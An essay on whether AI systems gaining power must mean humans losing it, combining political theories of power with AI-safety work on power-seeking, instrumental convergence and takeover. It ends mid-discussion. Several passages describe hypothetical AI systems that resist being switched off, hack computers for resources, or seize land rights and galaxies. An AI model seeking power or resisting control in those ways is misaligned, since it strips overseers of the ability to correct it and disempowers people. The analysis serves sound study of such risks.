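# Zero-Sum and Positive-Sum Power: Must AI Power Come at Human Expense?

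## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make decisions and manage resources that only humans used to control. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent such systems from doing serious harm, often describe the danger as AI systems gaining power and humanity losing it. Whether the gain requires the loss is a separate question. Political theorists debated whether one party's power must come at another's expense long before anyone asked this about machines.

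Suppose a city hands its building-permit decisions to an AI system. Permits that took four months now take ten days, and a baker who wants to convert a garage gets her answer before her lease offer expires. But when the system rejects an application, city officials cannot explain why. To reverse a decision, staff must put a file together by hand, and the office has let go most of the people who knew how. Who gained power from this change, and who lost it?

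The mayor might answer that nobody lost any power, since the officials wanted quick permits and now have them. A planning officer might answer that she used to decide what got built and no longer does. Both can be right, because they mean different things by "power".

### Three meanings of power

*Power over* is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed this definition in 1957. The planning officer had this kind of power when she could make a developer add a second staircase he did not want to pay for.

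*Power to* is the ability to bring about a range of outcomes, whatever the effect on others. Thomas Hobbes's general definition of power in *Leviathan*, as a person's present means to obtain some future good, is an example. Read (2012) points out in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* that Hobbes's wording doesn't require the good to come at someone else's expense.

*Collective power* is a group's capacity to achieve things by acting together, as when a city builds a flood wall that no household could build alone. Max Weber, Talcott Parsons and Hannah Arendt, whose accounts later writers most often start from, emphasize different meanings of power.

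Distinguishing these meanings of power makes the permit case look less like a single transfer. Power over builders has moved from the planning officer to either the system or whoever can change its settings, which may be the council or the company that supplies it. The baker's power to run a business has grown. The officer has more free afternoons for her other work, but she can no longer give applicants reasons or correct a bad refusal. The change in the city's collective power is the hardest to judge. More gets built, but if the council decided next year to favour cheap housing over offices, it is unclear whether it could get the system to follow or tell whether the system had.

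*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might end or permanently cripple civilisation, distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment. People delegate decisions all the time while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules. They become permanently disempowered when they survive but lose their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. By that standard, the city has delegated a great deal, but its people are not yet permanently disempowered, because reversal is slow and expensive but still possible.

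*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how a city might drift across that line. In its scenario, AI systems come to draft and interpret the rules until citizens cannot follow them without AI help, and government starts to bypass human input as a source of error or delay. The scenario is speculative and concerns states, but it fits the permit office uncomfortably well. Human review causes most of the delay there, and the speed that made the system worth buying also creates pressure to remove that review.

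### When gains and losses add up

The terms *zero-sum*, *positive-sum* and *negative-sum* come from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. Power is zero-sum when one party's gain equals the others' loss. It is positive-sum when the total grows and negative-sum when the total shrinks. A theory that allows all of these outcomes treats power as *variable-sum*.

Suppose the planning office has 6 points of power on an imaginary scale and the AI system has 4.

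| | Office | AI system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Zero-sum change | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Positive-sum change | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Negative-sum change | 5 | 3 | 8 |

In the zero-sum row, the changes are minus 2 and plus 2, which add up to zero. Some writers prefer the term *constant-sum* because the holdings add up to 10 rather than zero, but the idea is the same.

A fifth row could give the office 3 points and the system 12. The total would rise to 15, as in the positive-sum row, but the office would lose half of what it had. This change would be positive-sum if only the total counted. Read does not call it positive-sum, because a system can build up enormous power while placing it in very few hands and disempowering everyone else. He also rejects requiring that everyone gain, because that would rule out almost any reform that left the powerful worse off in some way.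 He does not settle where the line should fall between these two standards. The permit case therefore calls for looking at each party separately before adding up the total.

The belief that power is always zero-sum is very old. Read cites Benedict Anderson's finding that the ancient Javanese believed the quantity of power in the universe was constant, so that a concentration in one place meant a reduction elsewhere. The mercantilists, the economic policymakers of early modern Europe, believed that both power and wealth were zero-sum. Robert Gilpin, a twentieth-century theorist of international relations, disagreed with them about wealth, holding that two states can both grow richer, but agreed that one state's gain in power is necessarily another's loss.

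### Two separate distinctions

Power over others is not always zero-sum, and power to do things can be harmful.

Two countries that trade very little cannot influence each other much by threatening to stop. Suppose that over a decade one comes to rely on the other's grain, and the other on the first's fertiliser. Each can now extract concessions it could not have before, such as a lower tariff or a vote in an international body, so each has gained power over the other. The international relations scholar David Baldwin argued for a conception of power that allows this, in which A's ability to get B to do something grows together with B's ability to get A to do something. Read agrees with him, but complains that Baldwin gave the point only two pages and never described what such a relation looks like in practice.

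One objection comes from Hobbes, who held in a work earlier than *Leviathan* that power is only the excess of one person's power over another's, so equal powers in opposition destroy each other. On that view, the two countries' new leverage cancels out. This seems right when both want to win the same thing, but it seems wrong for the trading partners, because a concession on tariffs and a concession on a vote both happen and do not cancel. Each partner has given up some of its ability to ignore the other, which is a loss of power *to*.

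Power over one party can also leave that party better off. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and who fills which position. The players do things they would not otherwise do, but they have consented and they end up with more skill and better careers, so it would be odd to call them disempowered. Chambers (2006), in *Transforming Power*, makes the more general point that people can use power over others to empower them, and that the powerful may gain from doing so.

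Suppose two farmers want the same plot of land, and neither can give the other orders. If one gets the deed and builds a barn, the other cannot plant an orchard there. One farmer's ability to use the plot takes away the other's, so this is a case of "power to" that is zero-sum. The philosopher Peter Morriss treats power as an ability and says that power itself is never constant-sum, but even he admits that in some circumstances one person can gain it only when another loses it.

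People confuse the two distinctions partly because of how researchers measured power. Under Dahl's definition, the person who gives way need not be worse off. But applying the definition requires knowing what that person would otherwise have done, and in the studies of American local politics that followed, nearly everyone assumed that people would otherwise have done what they preferred or what served their interests. As a result, the most visible evidence of power was a contest that somebody lost. Read traces how a neutral definition became zero-sum in this way, without any argument that it had to.

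The permit office contains both patterns. When the system and the officer disagree about an application, only one of their answers can stand, which resembles the plot of land. Over a whole year's applications, both could get more done than before if the system cleared the routine cases and the officer kept a working right to overrule it on the difficult ones.

### Why AI systems might seek power

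The city gave the permit system its role without the system seeking it. Much of the worry about AI is instead about *AI power-seeking*, in which an AI system acquires resources, access or influence because they help with many different goals.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the standard account. It defines power as, roughly, anything that would be useful to many different agents with many different goals, such as money, computing power, energy, infrastructure and social influence. Some AI systems will make plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world good enough to represent what more money or computing power would allow. Plans that acquire such things will tend to achieve more of almost any objective, so a capable planner with a flawed objective will, by default, have a reason to acquire them in ways its designers did not intend. Staying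 switched on helps for the same reason. This tendency for the same means to serve very different goals is called *instrumental convergence*.

Carlsmith distinguishes power-seeking from ordinary malfunction using the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objective makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. This failure is harmful, but it is not power-seeking. It would become power-seeking if the system hacked into other computers to calculate its routing better, or resisted attempts to take the grid away from it.

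He also points to an early experiment in which OpenAI trained AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for finding them. The agents still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders even locked away ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could use them to climb over the defences. The hiders gained by taking an ability from the seekers. But the rewards had made the two sides rivals, so the experiment is better evidence of how agents come to value resources than of whether an agent without a rival would deprive anyone of them. Carlsmith cautions that the environment was very simple and that it is unclear how much planning the agents did.

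One objection is that many intelligent humans show little interest in power. Carlsmith replies that most people will not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. How much power an agent seeks depends on how hard it is to get and on the ethical and legal limits on the agent.

Philosophers have since examined more closely the general claim that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what we can predict about a rational agent without knowing its final goals. He finds some truth in the claim. An option that leaves open everything another does, and more, is at least as good for any goal. But often each option leaves open something the other doesn't. A system choosing between extra computing power and access to the land registry might do better with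 either, depending on its goals, and no general fact about power settles the choice. Tarsney argues that we can predict power-seeking more firmly in agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He concludes that neither the leading informal defence of instrumental convergence nor the mathematical theorems meant to prove it establish a version strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe.

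So it is reasonable to watch for power-seeking in capable, goal-directed systems, though the strength of the tendency is disputed. It matters more here that Carlsmith's definition, which is close to "power to", doesn't mention anyone losing power. An AI system that earns money or rents computers has gained power in his sense, but whether any person has less power as a result is a separate question. Bales observes that writers on AI takeover have put most of their effort into showing that AI systems might gain vast power, and comparatively little into showing that this would disempower humans.

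### Why the answer matters

*Human disempowerment* is a loss of human power, and anyone using the term has to state whose power is lost and in what sense. If every gain in AI power took an equal amount from people, limiting AI power would be a safety goal in itself. A regulator could count an AI system's budget, computing power and access rights, and treat each increase as a loss to humanity. A city with an AI permit system should then give that system as little power as the city can manage with.

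If AI power and human power can rise together, the goal is to protect human power. Limiting AI systems is one of several ways to do that, but a limit is wasteful if it only slows the baker down without preserving people's abilities. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) takes a similar position, proposing a framework in which humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. The city would then focus less on how many permits the system decides and more on whether residents can still shape what gets built.

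There is a case for limiting AI power even on this second view. People may be unable to tell in advance which gains in AI power will lead to human losses, and some of those losses would be hard to undo. Unlike an argument that power is zero-sum, this argument from caution weakens as methods of checking improve.

Neither view implies that people should keep every power they now have. Carlsmith says he does not assume it is always good for humans to keep power; he is concerned about AI systems outside human control disempowering people. Bales notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society differs from the loss of democratic control. A planning officer who took bribes and lost power would be like the dictator, on a smaller scale.

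Someone judging a system like the city's first needs to settle which meaning of power is at stake and whose power it is, since otherwise the mayor and the planning officer will keep misunderstanding each other. The next step is to test each premise of the argument that an AI system's gain in power leads to a human loss. Simple models, small enough to calculate by hand, can show whether both sides' power can rise. Whether it is likely to rise depends on circumstances such as scarce resources and how much the AI system still relies on people. The city can then choose a design for the system, check after a year of use which people have lost power, and pick a measure of risk that would reflect that loss.

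## Deciding what power means: Weber, Parsons and Arendt

The mayor, who thinks the permit office lost nothing, and the planning officer, who thinks she did, could each find support among prominent political theorists. These theorists define power differently, and adopting one of their definitions largely settles whether one party's gain has to be another's loss. The German sociologist Max Weber's definition is the closest to the officer's way of talking.

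### Getting one's way despite resistance

Weber defined power as an actor's capacity to realise his will "even against the resistance of others", in the wording Read quotes. The planning officer had this capacity when she could refuse a permit and her refusal stood even though the developer complained to the mayor.

Weber's definition covers power that meets no resistance, because he wrote "even against" resistance, which is weaker than "only against". A council leader who would get her library built whatever anyone thought has that power even in a year when everyone wants a library. Resistance would reveal her power, but she has it either way. The definition can look zero-sum because whenever one person overcomes resistance, somebody else's resistance has failed.

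Weber's definition also doesn't fix the total amount of power. Suppose two neighbours share a strip of land between their houses. One wants to pave it and the other wants to plant it, but each can stop the other, so it stays mud and neither can carry out their will. If they split the strip, each can do as they like with half of it, even if the other objects, so both have gained power in Weber's sense. Each has given up a veto over the other's half, but that is a loss only to someone who wanted the land left as mud or cares what the neighbour does.

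When two people want opposite things on a single question, at most one of them can have the power to prevail. The zero-sum reading extends this fact to power as a whole. It also tends to treat losing a decision as losing power. A developer whose application is rejected has lost only a decision if he can file a better one next month, but he would lose power if the city abolished appeals, even if he never meant to appeal.

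### How power came to look zero-sum

Hobbes had already made that extension in the *Elements of Law*, where he treated power as the excess of one person's power over another's. If one man can pull a rope with a force of 80 and his rival with a force of 60, the first has a net power of 20 and the second has minus 20. If both train until they can pull with forces of 110 and 90, their net powers don't change. Net powers defined this way always add up to zero, because each man's is his own force minus the other's.

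Read thinks that Hobbes, an unusually precise writer, deliberately left conflict out of his later definition in *Leviathan*. Readers accept the definition, then discover what happens when people like themselves pursue good things where goods are scarce and nobody can rely on trust or law. In that condition the best plan is to strike first, and one person's power threatens another's. This may not have to be true once there are courts and police.

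In Machiavelli's account of Rome, the Senate and the common people could gain power together, but only by conquering somebody else, and without an outside enemy they turned on each other. Two parties can therefore both gain power at the expense of a third, whose loss is easier to miss. For example, a city council and the company that supplies its permit system could both gain power over applicants who no longer have anyone to argue with.

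International relations theorists who call themselves realists, including Gilpin and John Mearsheimer, apply the zero-sum view to states. Mearsheimer holds that each state's overriding goal is to maximise its share of world power, which it can do only at the expense of other states. Shares add up to one, so a state's share can fall even as its forces grow. Suppose two states each have armed forces worth 100 on some scale, and one state's forces grow to 150 while the other's grow to 120. The first state's share rises from 50 to about 56 per cent and the second's falls to about 44 per cent, although the second can patrol more coast than before.

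Whether the second state has lost power depends on what its forces are for. If it expects to fight the first state, it has lost power. Read argues that the Realists need to assume that a state's power today, even in peacetime, depends on its chances of winning a future war. He advises against quickly dismissing or accepting this assumption, since nearly every modern political community has violent conflict in its history. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued in *Power and Interdependence* (1977) that military force is often irrelevant to disputes over trade or currencies, or among allies. But Read points out that they never said whether power stops being zero-sum in those disputes. A tariff negotiation, for example, can have a winner and a loser even when military force plays no part.

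The American sociologist C. Wright Mills made a similar argument about a single country. In *The Power Elite* (1956) he argued that real power in the United States was collecting in the hands of a small, privileged and irresponsible class. This claim about who has power could be true whether or not the total amount of power is fixed. It becomes a zero-sum claim only if we add that ordinary people lack power because the elite has it. The political scientist Keith Dowding, whom Read cites, calls this kind of step the "blame fallacy", because a group can be powerless without anyone stopping it. The tenants of a housing block may fail to get a bus stop because a developer has influence over the council, or because none of them has a free evening to organise.

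Political scientists who studied American communities in the 1960s and 1970s gave Dahl's neutral definition its zero-sum reading by looking for power in contests. Nelson Polsby defended this approach by arguing that open conflict comes closest to an experimental test of people's capacity to affect outcomes. Dahl would accept that an elite ruled only if its preferences conflicted with those of other groups and regularly prevailed. By that standard, he and his colleagues concluded that Americans had unequal power but that no single group got its way on every important decision. In the permit office, the same method would detect every application that the officer and a builder fought over but miss every one that she improved with a phone call.

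Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in 1962 that some people use their power to keep threatening issues from coming up for decision. They reserved the word "power" for conflicts of interests or values that involved a threat of severe sanctions, and called other effects on people "influence". The social theorist Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that the most effective power shapes what people want, so that the conflict never breaks out. These critics looked for power much more widely, but they still identified it by a conflict, even if the losing side could not see it.

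In 1974, Lukes defined A as exercising power over B when A affects B in a manner contrary to B's interests. Read says that this definition practically required a zero-sum view. Strictly, it makes every exercise of power harmful, which is slightly different from zero-sum because the harm need not equal anyone's gain or be a loss of power. By this definition, a salesman who talks a widow into a bad investment exercises power over her, and she may lose ten times what he earns. But the definition does leave out power like the basketball coach's, which benefits the players.

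In the expanded edition of 2005, Lukes replaced his 1974 definition of power. He now defined social power as an agent's ability to bring about significant effects, by furthering its own interests or by affecting the interests of others, for better or worse. He renamed his earlier concept "domination" and treated it as one kind of power. Domination in this sense requires harm, whereas other theorists use the word for being subject to someone's illegitimate power, which can happen even under a kindly ruler.

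Read suggests a reason for the change. People who want to throw off an oppressor need power over him, and some power over one another while the struggle lasts. If power over someone always harms that person, a successful revolt can only replace one set of oppressors with another. Read interprets the French philosopher Michel Foucault as accepting that conclusion. Lukes could not accept it without giving up his aim of challenging oppression.

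Read thinks the zero-sum view has lasted so long for good reason. Writers who start from it have produced some of the richest descriptions of political life, from Machiavelli's *Prince* to John Gaventa's 1980 study of an Appalachian valley, while most of its critics have written only a few pages of objections. Read finds two exceptions among the critics, one of whom is Talcott Parsons.

### Producing power before dividing it

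Parsons (1957), in *The Distribution of Power in American Society*, replied to Mills's *The Power Elite*. He disputed some of Mills's facts and objected to his view of power. As Parsons saw it, Mills treated power purely as a means for one group to get what it wants by preventing another from getting what it wants. Parsons thought it would be odd to view wealth that way. Wealth has to be distributed, because what one family owns another cannot own, but it also has to be produced first, and a society can produce more or less of it. He held that the same is true of power.

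On this account, a society produces a capacity to mobilise its resources for goals to which the public has committed itself, or might. The reference entry *collective and distributive power* puts Parsons's contrast in its simplest form, with distributive power as A's power over B and collective power as the power of A and B together. Distributive power is most prominent when there is a fixed amount to share. Collective power can grow, though the entry describes it as joint power over a third party, which recalls Machiavelli's Romans. A third party need not lose if A and B use their added power to build a flood wall, but probably does if they use it to control the only river crossing.

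In a second paper, *On the Concept of Political Power* (1963), Parsons used banks as a model to explain how a society could produce power. Suppose a hundred people each deposit 1,000 dollars in a bank, which keeps 20,000 dollars in reserve and lends 80,000 to a firm that builds a mill. The depositors still have 100,000 dollars in their accounts and the firm has 80,000 to spend, so their combined spending power has risen from 100,000 to 180,000 dollars. The bank can create this extra spending power because the depositors trust it, and if the mill does well, there will be new goods for the new money to buy.

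Citizens do something similar with obedience. They commit to following laws and supporting policies, including some not yet written, because they expect the government to use this added power for goals they share. If a government can count on a million people to follow a rationing order in a drought, it can plan the water supply in ways it could not if it had to bargain with each household. Force is necessary but secondary in both systems. Banks could not lend if no court would make borrowers repay, and governments could not plan if people could ignore the law whenever they liked.

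Power can then grow, as credit can. Parsons's main example was the New Deal, the expansion of the American government's role in the economy in the 1930s. People generally felt that something ought to be done and were ready to take on new obligations. Leaders who departed from routine turned that readiness into power that had not existed before.

Power can also collapse, as bank credit does. If too many depositors want their savings back at once, the bank fails and the credit disappears, even though nobody has stolen the money. Parsons saw a political counterpart in McCarthyism, the campaign of accusations against supposed communists in the early 1950s. The accusations moved power from some people to others, but they also reduced the total amount of power by destroying trust on which legitimate government depended.

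The zero-sum case arises when nobody is creating anything new. In an economy with no net investment, each new commitment replaces an old one, and one person grows richer only as another grows poorer. In a government that runs purely by routine, a department can gain more say only by taking it from another. Everybody still benefits from power that earlier generations created, as people in a stagnant town still use its bridges. Parsons could therefore explain zero-sum struggles as a special case, and say that Mills had mistaken it for the whole subject. Read thinks Parsons was also mainly responsible for bringing the terms "zero-sum", "power to" and "power over" into the study of power.

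Chazel (1964) raised an early French objection to the comparison with money. In *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, he argued that power is a concrete capacity that rests on command of force and exists before anyone recognises it as lawful. He also argued that money is a tool people use in their dealings, whereas power puts one person above another. He has a point about conquest, since an occupying army does not dissolve when the inhabitants stop believing in it. But its soldiers have to go on obeying their officers, and that obedience seems to depend on confidence, as a bank deposit does. Chazel's objection limits how far the analogy reaches, but it does not show that the total amount of power is fixed, because a hierarchy that rests on force can also become able to do more, or less, than before.

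Read's own objection is harder to answer. Parsons explained how a society's power grows but never how that growth reaches its members. He had described wealth as available both to a society and to the individuals and groups within it, but he did not do the same for power. Read compares him to an economist who can track GDP, a country's total output, but not median household income. If five households have 10 points of power each, their total is 50. If one then rises to 56 and the other four fall to 6 each, the total, which is what Parsons's theory is about, rises to 80 while the median falls from 10 to 6.

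Parsons also assumed that a society would use its collective power for collective goals, and offered no way to tell a shared goal from one that a privileged group passes off as shared. In his theory, citizens mostly create power for the government and then obey it, which they could also do under an oligarchy. So he had not refuted Mills, even if he was right about what power is, because an elite can gain power while the society as a whole loses it. Read adds that the theory covers only the central government of a modern state, but he thinks other writers could adapt it to a large corporation or to a body like the International Monetary Fund.

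In *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the historical sociologist Michael Mann applied Parsons's idea to the first states, which emerged in Mesopotamia, Egypt, China and elsewhere around 3000 BC. He treated these states as huge creations of collective power, with economies and armies under central control. Their organisation both served a purpose and exploited people from the start, and he thought that most of the people in them had lost by the change. People had once been able to evade social ties that did not suit them, but in the new states they could not escape and were, in his phrase, "constrained to accept civilization".

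Mann's account is speculative, as Read says, and there is little direct evidence of what an ordinary farmer in 3000 BC could do. But even as a possibility it counts against Parsons, because someone using only his theory would record an enormous gain and miss the losses. Most of Mann's early subjects lost the ability to leave, a kind of loss that is easy to overlook. In the permit office, the closest equivalent to leaving is that staff can still reverse a decision by putting together a file by hand.

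### Acting in concert

The political theorist Hannah Arendt gave citizens the central role in her account of power, whereas Parsons had given them a minor one. In *The Human Condition* (1958) she wrote that power "springs up between men when they act together and vanishes the moment they disperse". In *On Violence* (1970) she described it as the human ability to act in concert, which belongs to a group and never to an individual. On this view, a mayor whom everyone has stopped following has no power, even while still in office.

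Some writers group Arendt with Parsons because both treat power as collective, but Read thinks the similarity is superficial. Parsons treated power as a quantity that can rise, fall or stay level. For Arendt, power is closer to being either present or absent, since people are either acting together or they are not. She never asked whether one party's gain must be another's loss, so writers who cite her for a positive-sum theory attribute to her a position she did not take.

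The difference between them is also practical. In Parsons's account, a government can gain power when citizens give it their obedience and take no further part, whereas on Arendt's definition the power is gone if they all stop taking part. Suppose residents stop coming to planning meetings because the new permit system works so well. Parsons could count that as trust in the city, which the council can draw on for its next project. Arendt would have seen a loss, even if every new building were better than the old ones.

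Arendt called power an end in itself. She meant that governments use power to pursue particular goals, but the coming together of citizens precedes and outlasts those goals. Read gives the example of a person who votes for a candidate and so also helps to keep elections going, whether or not she thinks of it. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas took Arendt to be describing a rational search for consensus. Read disagrees, because the only agreement Arendt cared about was that these particular people belong together, and she was content for them to quarrel over policy. In her account, individual citizens also show what is distinctive about them by acting in public. Read counts this as a form of individual power, and Parsons has no equivalent.

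Arendt's separation of power from violence is the weakest part of her account. She held that the two are opposites, and even that the phrase "non-violent power" is redundant, though she admitted that they usually appear together. Her view draws on the sensible observation that a gunman can clear a town square but cannot get the crowd to come back and organise a festival. If power and violence were opposites, though, violence could never add to anyone's power and power could never make use of violence. Read shows that Arendt's own examples contradict this. She described the war in Vietnam as the defeat of superior violence by guerrillas who were badly equipped but had power because they were well organised. Yet the guerrillas also used violence effectively. Her totalitarian rulers turn to terror once they have lost power, but they need secret police and informers to carry it out, and she described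 these as a power basis. She also accused Weber of identifying power with violence, which Read calls inaccurate, since a person can overcome resistance by winning a vote.

Read thinks Arendt makes the same mistake as the writers who study only conflict, but in the opposite direction. Those writers see that politics mixes conflict and cooperation, yet they reserve the word "power" for conflict, while Arendt reserved it for cooperation. Lukes thought her definition defensible but out of line with what students of power care about. Read is kinder to her, because the free public action she prized is rare and fragile, and few others have described it so well. But such action grew slowly out of older, more coercive kinds of power, which still operate alongside it. Defining power to exclude them makes it hard to explain how public life began or what might end it.

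### Conflict and cooperation in one relationship

Some writers have tried to account for both conflict and cooperation. The sociologist Dennis Wrong concluded that power is both zero-sum and a collective resource, since both kinds are permanent parts of social life. Read finds this unhelpful because Wrong does not settle how each affects the other. The sociologist Anthony Giddens argued that power enables people as well as constraining them. Read replies that even a slaveowner "enables" a slave to carry out certain tasks, so the point applies to every society and can't be used to tell them apart. Franco Crespi, an Italian social theorist, came closer to a distinction. He argued that those who hold power can use it to keep people dependent, which reduces the power of others, or use it for education and opening up decisions, which increases everyone's power. But he gave little detail about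 which practices have which effect.

Read adds that benefits alone are poor evidence of power. A slave whose owner feeds him well benefits entirely through another person's act and gains hardly any power. The baker in the permit case is much better off, since she can use her permit for her own plans. But a quick permit adds less to her power if she can't count on getting one again.

In a 2010 article, the power theorist Mark Haugaard concludes that a working democracy increases the total power in a political system. In a state without democratic rules, the loser of a conflict may be excluded from power permanently. In a working democracy, the loser of an election accepts defeat because the rules that produced it also protect the loser's capacity to act and to win another time. Both sides therefore have an interest in keeping the rules. A single contest for one seat is still zero-sum, but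 over ten elections each party can expect to govern for part of the time, and neither has to fear that one defeat will exclude it permanently.

William Riker, an American political scientist, had studied the same contests in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) but deliberately left out the rules. He admitted that rival politicians have advantages in common, but set these aside to concentrate on how to win. Read objects that this makes the rules like the referee and touchlines in a football match, which nobody thinks about. Losing parties sometimes choose violence or secession instead of conceding, so keeping them inside the rules takes work, which Read counts as an exercise of power. He also attaches a condition to Haugaard's conclusion that democracy expands the power of all who take part. The losers need a real prospect of winning, and the conclusion becomes doubtful where the same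 people lose every time. By the same reasoning, an officer who overrules the permit system in one case out of twenty has more power than one who may object to every decision but never prevails.

The trading partners who each gain leverage over the other illustrate a possibility that Baldwin raised in a 1979 article on international relations. He drew on the work of Dahl and others, who had developed the idea of power as a type of causation. Because a cause must be a cause of something, Baldwin argued that nobody can say how powerful a state is without specifying over whom, to do what, in what situation and by what means. A fleet that can close a strait may be useless, or even counterproductive, for getting a neighbour to lower a tariff. Without a common unit for adding these kinds of power together, it is hard to believe that their total is fixed, and equally hard to claim that it has grown.

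Baldwin also thought the zero-sum view does practical damage. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, he held that most interesting situations in international politics mix conflict with cooperation, and that analysts who treat them as zero-sum games will almost certainly overlook the cooperation.

In *The Grammar of Social Power*, the philosopher Arash Abizadeh explains why people might think that all power among human beings is power over somebody. He takes the power to bring about outcomes as the basic idea. People often need others to bring about outcomes, and they confuse two kinds of power that involve others, power over them and *power with* them, which is the ability to achieve something with their help. A surgeon can operate only if an anaesthetist does his part, just as a tyrant can rule only if his guards do theirs. But the surgeon does not need to be able to make the anaesthetist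 do anything he would rather not do. Bales relies on the related distinction between power to and power over when he tests the argument that AI takeover would disempower people.

*Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988), a Harvard dissertation about whether everyone's power could increase at once, concludes that this is possible in principle and that people could at least approach it in practice. The conclusion depends on defining power chiefly as a person's capacity to realise an intention. If power meant only control of others, everyone could still gain some in the way Baldwin describes, but two rivals could not both gain control over each other on the same question.

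The table below lists what someone who holds each view would have to count. A measure of AI risk based on one row can miss a loss that appears in another.

| View | Counts as a gain | Counts as a loss | Can everyone gain at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber | Being able to carry out one's will on more matters, whoever objects | Being able to do so on fewer matters | Yes, except on a single question where people want opposite things |
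| Hobbes, *Elements of Law* | A bigger lead over a rival | A smaller lead | No |
| Mearsheimer | A larger share of world power | A smaller share | No |
| Lukes, 1974 | Being able to affect others against their interests | Harm to one's interests, noticed or not | No, because every exercise of power harms someone |
| Lukes, 2005 | More ability to bring about significant effects | Less of that ability | Yes |
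| Parsons | A society's greater capacity to mobilise resources for public goals | A smaller capacity, as when trust collapses | The society can gain, but Parsons does not explain what its members get |
| Arendt | People coming together to act | People dispersing, or violence taking the place of joint action | She does not ask, since power is either present or absent |
| Haugaard | Rules under which losers can compete again | Defeat that lasts for good | Yes, if losers have a real chance of winning later |
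| Baldwin | More influence over a named party on a named matter | Less influence over that party on that matter | Yes, two parties can each gain influence over the other |
| Abizadeh | Being able to bring about more outcomes, alone or with help | Being able to bring about fewer | Yes, where the outcomes are compatible |

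## Testing the step from AI power to human loss

Mearsheimer, and Hobbes in the *Elements of Law*, defined power so that nobody can gain it unless somebody else loses it. On a definition like theirs, it takes only two premises to get from AI power to human loss:

1. AI systems will gain power.
2. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
3. So people will lose power.

Bales sets out a version of this argument to test it. He notes that the losers in the second premise might be animals instead of people, but he considers this a small gap because widespread losses would probably reach people too. His main objection is that the two premises are about different kinds of power.

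### One word, two meanings

People who accept the first premise usually do so because of instrumental convergence, which predicts that AI systems will gain power *to*, meaning that they will become able to do more.

The second premise is false of "power to." In Bales's example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do things she could not do before, but so can the patients who recover. Tarsney makes the same point with a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, and they are so timid that if any one of them asked for something else, the others would agree. Each could get any pizza by asking for it, so each has absolute power over the order.

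The second premise is true only if it is about domination, meaning illegitimate power over someone. By definition, when one person comes to dominate another, the other loses something. In his summary, Bales says this of power over others in general, but his argument supports it only for domination. The general claim fails for the basketball coach, who gains power over his players without disempowering any of them.

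The argument now has two premises. The first is that AI systems will become able to do more. The second is that whenever one party comes to dominate another, the dominated party loses power. The conclusion is that people will lose power. Both premises could be true and the conclusion false, because neither implies that AI systems will dominate anyone.

Tarsney adds that power becomes at least partly rivalrous once people want different things and refuse to defer to each other. If one friend insists on anchovies on the pizza and another can't stand them, the first has the power to get anchovies only if the second lacks the power to stop it. AI power would come at people's expense only if there were a conflict like this between them, and the argument doesn't include one.

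Bales calls the second premise the claim that power has a "dual nature", and avoids the term "zero-sum" because it would commit him to a stronger claim. Suppose a landlord gains the right to enter a tenant's flat without notice. He gains a convenience, and she loses the ability to keep people out of her home. To call this zero-sum, someone would have to show that the landlord gained the same thing the tenant lost, and that the gain and loss are equal when measured in a common unit. The dual-nature claim requires only that every gain brings somebody some loss, of any kind or size.

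The weaker claim is easier to defend, so Bales is being generous to the argument he is testing. His choice also strengthens his counterexample. If power were zero-sum, every gain would bring an equal loss, and therefore some loss, so a single gain that takes no power from anyone, like the cancer cure, refutes both claims.

### Three kinds of human loss

Since the short argument fails, anyone who expects AI power to leave people worse off has to specify what people would lose. Bales distinguishes three possibilities.

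One is domination. Small changes to the coach example, which comes from the philosopher Amy Allen, show where domination begins. Suppose the coach keeps the players' passports in his safe and makes them paint his house on Sundays. He still decides what they do with their time, as the honourable coach did, but they have not agreed to it and he is not doing it for them. Bales stays mostly neutral about what makes power illegitimate, but he says one likely factor is whether its holder can use it against the interests of those under it, or without regard to those interests.

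*Incapacitation* is the loss of the ability to build a good day-to-day life, which includes getting food and shelter, making friends and doing things that seem worthwhile. It can happen without anyone giving orders. Suppose an AI system that runs data centres buys all the water rights in a valley. The farmers can still make their own decisions, but they can no longer irrigate, and within a few years most of them have sold their farms and left.

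*Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. It would happen if AI systems decided which diseases get research money, how cities grow and whether anyone settles other planets, and no human had a say. The term applies to humanity as a whole, so a dictator who ruled the world through obedient AI systems would not disenfranchise humanity, because a human would still be deciding. Almost everyone would lose power in that case, but Bales treats this danger separately and concentrates on AI systems that seize power for themselves.

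In Bales's most difficult case, people keep control of most of the Earth while AI systems take over the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People live well and run their own affairs, but they have no say in nearly everything that happens. Human power might not fall at all in absolute terms, but people's share of total power would fall almost to zero. Some would deny that people have lost any power. Bales leaves the question partly open because he thinks whether "disempowerment" is the right word depends partly on how bad the outcome is. He adds that if the AI systems had moral status, their larger say might be fair once they existed, but this would not show that people should want to create them.

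### Power that goes unused

An AI system might be able to control people and never do so. According to republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy, those people would already have lost their freedom, because the ability to control them is itself a form of domination.

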